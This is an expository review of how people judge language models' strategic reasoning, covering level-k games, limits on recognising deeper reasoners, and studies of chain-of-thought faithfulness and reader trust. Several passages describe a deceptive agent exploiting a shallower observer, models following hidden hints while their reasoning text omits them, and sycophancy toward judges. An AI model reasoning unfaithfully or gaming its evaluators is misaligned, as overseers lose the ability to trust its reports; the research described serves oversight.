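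The same problem may explain some of the low scores in the table. In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12. If the opponent sometimes bids too much, bidding one more than the level-k reply earns more, at least against opponents at levels 1 to 8. The language models were exactly right in at most 18% of these trials but within one level in 78% to 90%. In the Nash demand game, the level-k reply to a level-1 opponent is to ask for 18. If that opponent sometimes makes errors, asking for 18 would earn about 6 points on average, while asking for 15 would earn more than 10. A language model that allowed for errors would have received no credit in either game.

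### Depth expressed and depth used

Even a judge who reads a message perfectly learns only what the writer expressed. For the highest level, the instructions in the 2026 replication state that if the player reasoned further, "this was not expressed in the statement". The player may therefore have reasoned beyond the highest level.

A player might leave steps out because the method rewards persuasion, and a partner who gets lost in a three-step argument may respond better to "trust me, people always go lower than you expect". Another player might choose a number on a hunch and then invent an argument for it. Having to write a message might also make people reason more than they otherwise would.

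Some evidence counts against the last possibility. The 72 students' suggested moves in the beauty contest averaged 36.56, close to the 36.73 in Nagel's experiment, where players had no partner to persuade. Their moves in the Extreme game also resembled those in Goeree and colleagues' experiment. But moves in Burchardi and Penczynski's experiment, which used the same team-message method, averaged 43.93, so groups of students differ enough to hide a moderate effect. Reading a partner's message may have had more influence, since the students' final moves averaged only 31.36.

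Wang and colleagues also compared each student's results in the beauty contest and the Extreme game. The moves were uncorrelated (−0.02), while the levels taken from the messages had correlations of 0.26 on the strict reading and 0.27 on the generous one. The researchers suggest that students have a stable depth of reasoning that can be seen in their messages but not in their moves. Neither message correlation was significant at the usual 5% level. Different assistants classified the two games, so an impression of a student from one game could not have influenced the level assigned in the other. But students who explain their reasoning fully will tend to get higher levels in both games than students who reason equally deeply but write little, so writing habits alone could produce a correlation this small.

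Models also differ in their writing habits. When they saw only past moves, DeepSeek wrote that the opponent was reasoning about its choice in 66% of trials, and Sonnet did so in 6%. All four models were more accurate in the trials where they wrote this. Yet a judge who ranked the models by how often they wrote it would have put Sonnet last, even though Sonnet's overall accuracy works out to about 21%, against 17% to 18% for the other three.

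The strict reading also assumes that anyone who writes out two steps of reasoning worked through at least two. That is a fair assumption about a student playing an unfamiliar game, but a language model may be repeating a published explanation of the game. Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers and payoffs of the 11–20 game partly to prevent this, but a model could still choose a number first and then write a new, correct chain of reasoning to justify it.

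## Can a judge recognise reasoning deeper than their own?

The research assistants in the team-message experiments could only record steps they could follow. Given five steps of nested reasoning, they might have recorded the first two and mistaken the rest for confusion. A formal argument about artificial agents implies that something like this has to happen, because a reasoner of limited depth cannot represent anyone who reasons more deeply. The argument holds for those agents, but a human judge is in a different position.

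### Why a shallow reasoner misreads a deep one

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes a framework, first introduced in 2005, for agents that have to plan while unsure about the world and about one another. Each agent keeps a list of models of the other agent and gives each a probability.

Interactive POMDPs build models of agents from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats what others do as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines the situations a level-l agent can imagine as IS(l) = S × M(l − 1). Each one combines a state of the physical world, from S, with a model of the other agent, from M(l − 1), that goes no deeper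 than level l − 1.

The argument has three premises:

1. A reasoner of depth k explains other people's behaviour by choosing from a list. The list contains reasoners shallower than k and simple patterns such as random choice.
2. The reasoner moves belief towards whichever model on the list predicts the behaviour best. A model that isn't on the list can never gain any belief.
3. Anyone who reasons at depth k or deeper is not on the list.

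It follows that the reasoner will put deeper behaviour down to a shallower type or to chance.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the levels of nested beliefs for a practical reason and a logical one. In practice, no computer can finish working out an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and even a few levels take a lot of computation. With M models at each level, a level-l agent has to solve roughly Mˡ planning problems, so five models and four levels require about 625. The logical reason is self-reference. To be sure of playing perfectly, an agent would have to model the other agent's model of it, which would include the first agent's model of the other, and so on. They compare this to the halting problem, where no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

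Logically, no reasoner can be ready for every possible opponent, but that doesn't rule out someone who reasons at two levels learning to reason at three.

The 11–20 game, where a level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, and so on, provides an example of this misreading. Suppose a level-2 observer assumes that every player is level 0, level 1 or random. To allow for slips, the observer expects level-0 and level-1 players to ask for their level's number 91% of the time and each of the other nine numbers 1% of the time. The player is in fact level 3 and asks for 17 in every round.

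| Observer's belief | Level 0 | Level 1 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| After one 17 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 52.6% |
| After two | 4.1% | 4.1% | 91.7% |
| After three | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.1% |

After three rounds, the observer is almost certain that the most strategic player is picking numbers at random. Without the random model on the list, the observer would have stayed evenly split between level 0 and level 1 throughout the game, because 17 is an equally unlikely slip for both.

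The example also shows a weakness in the argument. A level-2 observer can work out that 18 is the best reply to 19. To understand 17, they only have to imagine another player who thinks as they do. The framework rules this out by definition, since an observer who did it would count as level 3. The premises therefore describe what a reasoner is representing at a given moment, but provide little information about what they could represent with more time or a hint.

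### Noticing that something is wrong

The observer ignored evidence against the random model because the observer's method only compares the models with one another. A random player would choose the same number in all three rounds only once in 100 games on average, so three 17s in a row fit the random model badly. The other models on the list fit even worse.

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) add a separate check for whether any model on the list fits well enough. They test it in simulations, mainly of a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

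The receiver knows two kinds of simple sender. One makes random offers. The other wants to keep a minimum share, starts with offers close to zero, and raises them when the receiver refuses. The receiver refuses low offers from the second kind to push the next one up, but accepts everything from a random sender because refusing achieves nothing.

A sender one level deeper than the receiver can exploit this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a sender of the second kind would hardly ever make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and keeps accepting offers even after the sender cuts them sharply. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's minimum share.

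The same thing happened one level up in a second game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A depth-1 player tried to bluff a depth-2 player, who recognised the bluff. The depth-1 player mistook its opponent's successful moves for random errors.

The added check asks two questions about each type of sender on the receiver's list:

- **Does the series of offers look typical of this type?** In one version of the test, the program simulates many series of offers from the type and compresses each one with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. If the real series compresses much better or worse than the simulated ones, it isn't typical. A long run of identical low offers compresses too well to be random.
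- **Has the receiver earned about as much as this type would have given?** A receiver who has earned far less than a random sender would have handed over is probably not facing a random sender.

If a type fails either question, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no types are left, the receiver concludes that the sender is something it can't model and refuses all further offers. Refusing costs the receiver money too, but a deep sender can foresee the refusal and has a reason to avoid provoking it.

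With one choice of settings, the check cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceptive sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount. In the second game, both players ended up with nothing, whereas without the check one steadily lost to the other.

The protection depends heavily on how strict the check is. The journal version of *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 combinations of settings, with 50 simulated games for each. Strict settings made the receiver refuse offers from senders who really were random. Against one of the deceptive senders, some combinations left the receiver with less than half of what it earned with no check.

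The simulations are also easier for the receiver than real life would be. The receiver knows exactly how every simple type behaves, no sender changes type during a game, and a mismatch can only come from the sender's depth. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that an honest mistake or a wrong starting belief could trigger the same alarm, and that the receiver still can't tell what the sender is trying to do. Even a sender shallower than the receiver expected could trigger it. But the deceptive sender knows how the check works, which makes the test harder than one against an unprepared opponent.

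A judge could detect that a model is following an unfamiliar rule by comparing many answers, though not from a single one. Suppose a model answers 20 questions about nested beliefs, and its answers match neither those the judge gets by following only part of the chain of beliefs nor the scatter expected from guessing. If the answers also stay the same when the judge rewords the questions, the model is following some rule the judge hasn't thought of. That rule might be deeper reasoning, but it might equally be a consistent misreading of who was in the room. The judge still wouldn't know whether the answers were right, but would know to get help before marking them wrong.

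### Checking a chain that someone else wrote

The receiver in the ultimatum game sees only offers, has to respond before the next one arrives, and faces a sender who chose those offers to mislead it. A judge usually has a finished answer and no deadline, and often has a reasoning text as well. The text matters most because it can supply the model missing from the judge's list, in which case the third premise no longer applies.

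A text might argue that a level-7 player in the 2/3 beauty contest should choose 2.9. Few people would reason that many levels deep themselves, but each level adds only one multiplication by two thirds, so a judge with a calculator can confirm all seven in under a minute. A judge who might lose track can mark their place on paper, while the agents in the formal argument have no equivalent aid.

Self-reference is seldom a problem for a judge either. Amy, Ben and Carol have no beliefs about the person grading the question, so the judge can study their beliefs without being part of the story. A model trained to give answers that people approve of could be an exception, because it may have learned what judges accept. That would put it in something like the deceptive sender's position, even if it has no intention to deceive.

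A strategic answer can be much harder to produce than to check, as the two-player beauty contest shows. With only two players, choosing 0 can never lose. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play two versions of this game. Only 16 chose 0 in at least one version, and six chose it in both.

The proof that 0 is safe is short. Suppose the two numbers are a and b, with a the smaller. Their average, (a + b)/2, is halfway between them. Two thirds of the average is lower, so it is closer to a. The lower number therefore always wins, and no number is lower than 0. Following the proof doesn't require reasoning about nested beliefs. Most of the 56 students who never chose 0 could probably have checked the proof, although nobody asked them to.

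A control task in the same experiment supports the same conclusion. Students saw the numbers that eight computer players had chosen, could use a calculator, and had to pick a number of their own. This time 59 of the 72 gave the best response, so most of them could work it out once they no longer had to guess what the others would do. This is only indirect evidence about how well people check an answer, because the students still had to produce one.

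A judge with a reliable answer key can mark the final answer even if they cannot reason as deeply as the model. They would still need to read the model's reasoning to say how it reached that answer.

### When checking is no easier than producing

All of this assumes that an error will be visible in some line of the text, but omissions are harder to catch.

Suppose a model is advising someone who is about to play the 11–20 game against one of Arad and Rubinstein's students. It compares three requests. It points out that 20 earns exactly 20, that 19 earns 20.2 on average because 6% of the students asked for 20, and that 18 earns 20.4 because 12% asked for 19. It recommends 18. Every number is right and so is the comparison, but the model has left out some better requests:

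| Request | Share of students asking for one more | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 20.0 |
| 19 | 6% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 12% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 30% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 32% | 22.4 |

A judge who checks the advice line by line will approve it. To reject it, the judge has to think of requesting 17, which the advice leaves out. That is easy here because the judge can work through all ten possible requests. In a negotiation, where the range of possible offers is open-ended, finding the missing option may take as much skill as giving good advice. One proposed remedy is debate between models, since the opposing model can be rewarded for pointing out what the first omitted.

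Checking that a solution works can be easier than checking that no better one exists. A completed sudoku can be checked from the grid alone. The claim that a plan is the best one against another agent covers every reply that agent might make, every answer to each reply, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that finding such a plan for a fixed number of rounds is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems have no short proof of the kind a sudoku has. This result applies to the worst case, however, and most of the games that researchers use to test language models are small enough for a computer to solve completely.

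Stories have the same kind of gap. A model might write, "Carol went home after the cake went into the pantry, so she thinks it is in the pantry." A judge who looks up the sentence where Carol leaves will find that it supports this step. But if Ben phones her two paragraphs later to say the cake is now in the oven, the step is wrong. To rule this out, the judge has to search the whole story for anything that could have changed Carol's belief, then do the same for the next step, which is much of the work of answering the question.

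A judge who checks the reasoning line by line also can't tell whether 2.9 is a good choice in the beauty contest, because that depends on how deeply the other players reason.

If the model writes no explanation, or only "I would go with 17", the judge loses most of their advantages over the receiver in the ultimatum game. They must infer the depth of the model's reasoning from its behaviour, and can consider only the explanations they think of themselves.

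### What people assume about a model's depth

The formal argument predicts that people will underestimate a deep reasoner. People can also make the opposite mistake. In the AIhub interview *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026), Nitay Alon warns that claims about theory of mind in language models could lead people to overthink what the models will do.

Barak and Costa-Gomes's April 2024 experiment gives some idea of what people then expected from models. Seventy-two students played a three-player 2/3 beauty contest twice for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, which the instructions described as "advanced language models". Nobody learned any results until the end.

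| | Against people | Against models |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice | 29 | 23 |
| Chose 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Average without the zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |

Half of the students chose a lower number against the models, by 18.2 on average. Just over a third chose a higher one, by 7.3 on average, and the rest didn't change. Much of the overall difference came from more students choosing zero, up from three to 11.

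Students who were good at this kind of reasoning seem to have been more likely to choose 0 against the models (about 36%, compared with 10% of the others), but the difference is not significant at the 5% level. Barak and Costa-Gomes identified these students by three tests, including whether they chose 0 in a two-player game. They also give the size of this group as 12 in one place and 17 in another, so the breakdown by ability is uncertain.

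Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said that the models would be able to reason their way to 0 or would already know the game. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize, and one expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. Cooperation is an odd reason to settle on 0, because the players would split the prize equally if they all chose 25 or any other number. The answers of these five students also show that choosing 0 does not always reflect a belief that the models reason deeply.

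Two months earlier, the experimenters had given ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 the same problem, and both models had chosen 50. Claude worked out that the target could not be above about 67, then picked 50 as a balance between too high and too low. ChatGPT recommended a number near the middle and called this a common strategy from the "centipede game", which is a different game. Counting steps from 50, neither model had taken any step of reasoning about the other players, though both answers used plenty of strategic vocabulary.

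The students who overestimated the models did no worse for it. Against two players who both choose 50, every whole number from 0 to 49 wins outright. Even if a student chooses 0, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. So the students could not have learned from the game that they were wrong, even if they had seen the result of each round.

A judge with similar expectations might credit a vague answer with several steps of reasoning that the model never carried out. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the students predicted the models' choices and never saw their explanations.

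The drop from 29 to 23 may also be partly due to students having thought about the game for longer, since they all played against people before playing against models. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was the first task, which left the most room for this kind of learning. Without that session, the difference shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153). The share of zeros still rises from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this increase isn't significant at the 5% level either (p = 0.066).

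ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 are several generations old. Current models can often make the right level-k move when they know their opponent's level, as Zhang and Sarkar found, so an expectation that was far too high in 2024 may be more accurate today. People have also spent two more years using these systems and reading about them, which could have raised or lowered their expectations.

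## Do readers understand what a model's reasoning text shows?

If every step of a model's reasoning text holds and none is missing, the argument is valid. But the model may have reached its answer in some other way, which matters to a judge who wants to know how deeply it reasoned.

For example, a model might track only Carol as a shortcut on the third-order cake question, then write a valid text that also covers Amy and Ben because explanations of these puzzles usually mention everyone.

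*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a reasoning text as faithful when information in the prompt influences the answer through the text, and unfaithful when that information bypasses the text, however plausible the text looks. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes one form of unfaithfulness, in which the model forms a belief first and both the text and the answer follow from it. It predicts that real models will mix reasoning with after-the-fact explanation.

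A text can also be faithful without being valid. If a model misreads when Carol left, relies on the mistake and writes it down, the text is an accurate record of a bad argument. Grading the argument only requires checking whether it is valid. But classifying a written explanation by level, as the research assistants did with students' messages, shows how deeply the model reasoned only if the text is faithful.

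### Which sentence mattered?

Readers cannot treat a reasoning text as a record of how the model worked unless they can at least recognise which earlier sentences influenced later ones. Levy and colleagues used their deletion method to test whether readers can do this, on 30 texts in which two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset.

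After each deletion, the model always chose the most probable next word, so chance could not alter the result. A language model then rated, from 1 to 10, how similar the rewritten later sentence was to the original in meaning and role. If the two differed enough, the deleted sentence counted as influential.

Eighty people each answered 50 questions. Each question highlighted a sentence in a model's reasoning text, and participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. The instructions explained what to look for, and a hint gave the first words the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing.

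Participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a background in science or engineering scored 28% and others 30%, and those who already knew about reasoning texts did no better than the rest. Having a master's degree or using AI often made no significant difference either. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds per question, and taking longer did not help.

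Pooling participants' judgements helped only a little. At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the 50 questions, and that answer was right on ten of them (40%), compared with about six expected by chance. With so few questions, the result is consistent with both guessing and a consensus that is right slightly more than half the time.

The average combines a score of 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts with one of only 20.9% on Qwen's. The score on Qwen's texts is below chance, so something in them drew participants towards the wrong sentences. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured influence in another way and also found notable differences between models and between subject areas. Readers' accuracy on two models' mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on other models or subject areas.

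### What a deletion measures

In the paper's example about sprints, the influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." It contains no numbers or facts about the running, so no calculation can follow from it. A reader looking for a premise would choose another sentence and get the question wrong. Deleting the sentence may have changed how the model presented its work but not what it calculated.

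In three other questions, at least half of the participants agreed on a sentence that was not the influential one:

| Problem | Later sentence | Readers' usual choice | Influential sentence | Later sentence after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 16 glasses | "Wait, is that right?" | A discounted glass costs $3 | "Okay, let's see." | Begins to state the total cost |
| Sheep in three cities | Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many as Seattle | Seattle has 20 sheep | Turns to how Charleston's number gives Toulouse's |
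| Profit on a house | A 100% increase is doubling | A 100% increase would double the value | The repairs raised the value by 150% | Begins with 150% of the original value |

The glasses problem resembles the sprint example. An opening remark with no content affected whether the model checked its total many sentences later. This is a surprising fact about the model, but it is unrelated to the price of glasses.

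In the sheep problem, the calculation needs both the sentence readers chose and the influential sentence. Readers chose the first statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep. The text repeats this just before the later sentence, so deleting the first statement removes no information, and the test marked the readers wrong.

Always taking the most probable word also makes the measure uneven. When two continuations are 51% and 49% likely, deleting a sentence can change which one the model writes even if the effect on the probabilities is tiny, and the sentence then counts as influential. But a deletion that lowers the probability of the original continuation from 95% to 60% counts as having no influence, because the model still writes the same thing.

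The 29% therefore shows mainly that people cannot predict which deletions will change what a model writes next. This is still evidence against using the text to infer how the model reached its answer, because readers often agreed on which steps led to which, but the model's behaviour did not fit their account. The figure does not measure whether people can check the stated argument. None of the problems involved anyone's beliefs or strategies, so the figure could be higher or lower for reasoning about what people think.

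### Checking the stated argument

People can be very good at finding a mistake in a short text. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people texts by GPT-5 in six formats and planted one error in some of them. With ordinary step-by-step text, readers identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct texts.

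The same people agreed with each other much less when they were asked which step led most directly to the answer. For step-by-step text, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lim and colleagues had no independent record of which step mattered, but if there was one such step, many readers must have missed it.

The 95.5% probably overstates how well a judge would do with a long text about nested beliefs. The texts averaged about four steps, and the planted errors in this format were all in arithmetic or symbolic and logical problems. Each format also had only 50 readings in this part of the study, counting both faulty and correct texts.

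Readers did worse with social material. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a description of a social situation, and a model's explanation of why someone's behaviour was or was not acceptable. Most of the explanations contained a planted error.

| Planted error | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
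| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error where there was none, some of the 39.4% presumably had the wrong reason. Omissions were also the most common error in unaltered explanations. An explanation of a nested belief that leaves out Ben contains an omission, so a judge who would notice a contradiction may often miss it.

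### Influence on the final answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid the problem of near ties by measuring probabilities. They stop a text at a given point, have the model continue from there 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original final answer. If V is the probability of reaching that answer before a step and Q is the probability after it, the step's influence is

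A = Q − V

They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changes the probability by more than ten percentage points.

One of their examples is a geometry solution in which two sentences raise a possible error and look equally important. The first is about the problem setup, and the probability does not change. The second is about the coordinates of one point and leads the model to find a wrong sign, and the probability rises from about 52% to about 94%.

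Du and colleagues then had language models read solutions and pick out the consequential steps. The best model without special training scored about nine times lower than the measurement noise would have allowed. Training helped, but mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in those solutions, compared with 8–16% in solutions that ended correctly. (Only 1.8% of all steps were consequential.)

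The solutions came from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and no people took part. Still, the result suggests that Levy's participants may have been looking for something that is barely visible in the text. If so, more expertise or effort would not have helped them much.

Easy mathematics problems may also be poorly suited to finding influential sentences. Levy's problems came from GSM8K. Du and colleagues found that fewer solutions had a consequential step on GSM8K than on AIME, a mathematics competition, where almost every solution had at least one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that when researchers altered arithmetic in GSM8K reasoning texts, the model bypassed the alteration in 91–96% of cases. A model judge classified these cases, and human annotators disagreed with some of its finer distinctions.

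Questions about deeply nested beliefs are probably more like the competition problems, since extended thinking greatly raised models' scores on the certified questions from You and colleagues. Writing the reasoning text evidently helped, but the scores don't show which sentences made the difference.

A logically necessary step can also score zero, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model answers "the fridge" in all 50 continuations, whether they start before or after it writes that Ben expects Carol to look there. The step scores zero, but every continuation from the earlier point may have included the same thought in other words. Du and colleagues go too far, though, when they describe problems whose answer has a high probability at the start as effectively solved before the response begins. Each continuation contains its own reasoning, and the model may need it every time.

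### Influences the text leaves out

A more direct test of faithfulness is to put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint. Du and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That comparison used only sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with the user.

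The answer a user sees can also differ from what the model wrote while thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint. The thinking text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The hint probably did not cause all 10,506 wrong answers, since some of the models would presumably have made the same mistake without it. The rate varies so much between models that a judge cannot assume one model's visible answers match its thinking as often as another's do.

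Du and colleagues tested how a hint affects a model's social judgements. They took 100 anecdotes in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and added an opinion that the writer was not. Qwen3-1.7B agreed with that opinion 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the hint. The share of its reasoning texts with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. A reader usually could not have found what decided the answer in those texts, because the deciding influence was in the prompt.

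A judge can apply the same idea to nested beliefs by changing the story instead of rereading the model's reasoning. For example, if Dan secretly looks through the window, a model that tracks only Dan should change its answer, but one that follows the whole chain of beliefs should not.

### Length, tone and apparent helpfulness

Judges seldom run such tests, and features unrelated to correctness can affect how much they trust an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered trivia and academic subjects, and most participants lacked the expertise to answer the academic ones unaided.

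Readers of the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the confidence of the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, readers' estimates became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

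The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but the effect of length may well persist because it concerns readers. Participants did not estimate depth of reasoning, but a text that repeats the same two layers of belief several times might look deeper than one that covers five layers in five lines.

Confident wording can also make readers less careful without making them more trusting. Park and colleagues wrote their explanations in hedged, neutral and confident versions. The odds that a reader reported an error were about 40% lower for the confident version than for the neutral one, but trust ratings were practically the same. A study that measured only trust would therefore have missed the effect. Trust was closely tied to agreement with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82), so the ratings may mostly have measured whether readers liked the conclusion.

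*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared kinds of explanation on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants could seldom solve these problems themselves. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the answers, half of which were wrong. Each condition had 25 participants, who earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful |
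|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | n/a |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The figures for the full text therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning texts make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both, but the increase for wrong answers was about four judgements in a hundred. The summaries matter in practice because, the paper notes, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary instead of the full text.

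Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning text helpful. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they did not find it helpful. They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a text helpful because they already believed its conclusion.

Readers rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, at 83.0%, and the full reasoning text scored lowest. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the argument after R1 had answered, so it was not a record of how R1 reached its answer.

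## How accurate are human ratings, and what does agreement prove?

Researchers who ask people to rate a model's reasoning often have no independent record of which ratings are right, but they can have several people rate the same material and report how often the ratings match. High agreement is stronger evidence of accuracy when the raters would rarely have agreed by chance and don't tend to make the same mistakes.

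### Agreement and chance

The simplest way to report agreement is as a percentage of the items judged. Suppose two judges read 100 answers to nested-belief questions and label the reasoning behind each one "deep" or "shallow":

| | Second judge: deep | Second judge: shallow |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: deep | 85 | 5 |
| First judge: shallow | 5 | 5 |

Suppose two judges label the same 100 answers "deep" or "shallow" and agree on 90 of them. Each judge uses "deep" 90 times and "shallow" 10 times. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, without reading the answers, they would both say "deep" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "shallow" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

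Cohen's kappa measures how far the judges got from chance towards perfect agreement. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the same judges had agreed on 45 deep answers and 45 shallow ones, their agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on both the judges and the mix of answers. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more judges.

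Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items. Alpha works for any number of judges, even if some skipped items. It also lets researchers treat the difference between a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than the difference between a 1 and a 5. For the 100 answers above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

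These corrections for chance agreement can produce strange results when nearly every verdict is the same. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people and a model judge check 200 reasoning texts about a game of hidden roles. On one criterion, both people passed all 200 texts and the model judge passed 199. Each person agreed with the model judge on 99.5% of the texts, yet kappa was 0, because anyone who passed every text would agree with that judge just as often. Saad and colleagues also report a version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.99. The 0.99 describes the verdicts better, but the 0 is a useful warning, because a judge who passes every text gives no evidence that they can tell a good one from a bad one.

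### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose each of the 100 answers is either deep or shallow. On each of the ten answers where the judges differ, exactly one judge is wrong, so they made at least ten errors in 200 verdicts and their average accuracy is at most 95%. If they were also both wrong about the 90 answers on which they agree, their average accuracy would be only 5%. In general, two judges who agree on a proportion Pₒ of yes-or-no verdicts have an average accuracy between (1 − Pₒ)/2 and (1 + Pₒ)/2. Higher agreement therefore raises their maximum possible accuracy but doesn't prove that they are more accurate.

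Agreement would be much better evidence of accuracy if judges made their mistakes independently. Two such judges, each right with probability a whichever answer is correct, would agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agreed 90% of the time and did better than chance, each would be right about 95% of the time.

People who judge nested beliefs probably don't make independent errors, because they can all take the same shortcuts. If a text mentions Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan but includes reasoning only about what Dan thinks, two judges who estimate depth by counting names will both call it deep. Levy and colleagues' readers, for instance, often agreed on the wrong sentence. Verdicts are even less independent when judges discuss them first, as the research assistants who classified players' messages did.

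### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

Testing a judge on answers already known to be sound or unsound shows what share of the sound answers the judge passes and what share of the unsound ones the judge rejects. Researchers can use these two rates to correct the judge's pass rate on new answers.

Say a judge passes 80% of sound answers and rejects 70% of unsound ones, and so wrongly passes the other 30%. If p is the true share of sound answers in a new batch, the judge's pass rate will be

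pass rate = 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

If the judge passes 50% of the batch, p is (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5, or 40%. The general formula is

p = (pass rate + rejection rate − 1) / (acceptance rate + rejection rate − 1)

where the acceptance rate is for sound answers and the rejection rate for unsound ones. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

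In a batch of 100, this judge would pass 32 of the 40 sound answers and 18 of the 60 unsound ones. The correction recovers the total of 40 sound answers, but it doesn't show which 18 of the 50 passed answers are unsound. Any one passed answer therefore still has a 36% chance of being unsound.

The accuracy of the corrected figure also depends on how accurately the two rates behind it were measured. If the 70% rejection rate comes from a test with 50 unsound answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The estimated share of sound answers would then range from about 19% to 52%, even if the acceptance rate were known exactly.

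Weak judges make this much worse. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw a full reasoning text accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. If similar judges accepted 60% of a new batch, the formula would estimate that about 29% of the answers were right. If they accepted 65%, the estimate would be 52%. If a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the formula divides by zero, and the judge's pass rate gives no information about how many answers in the batch are right.

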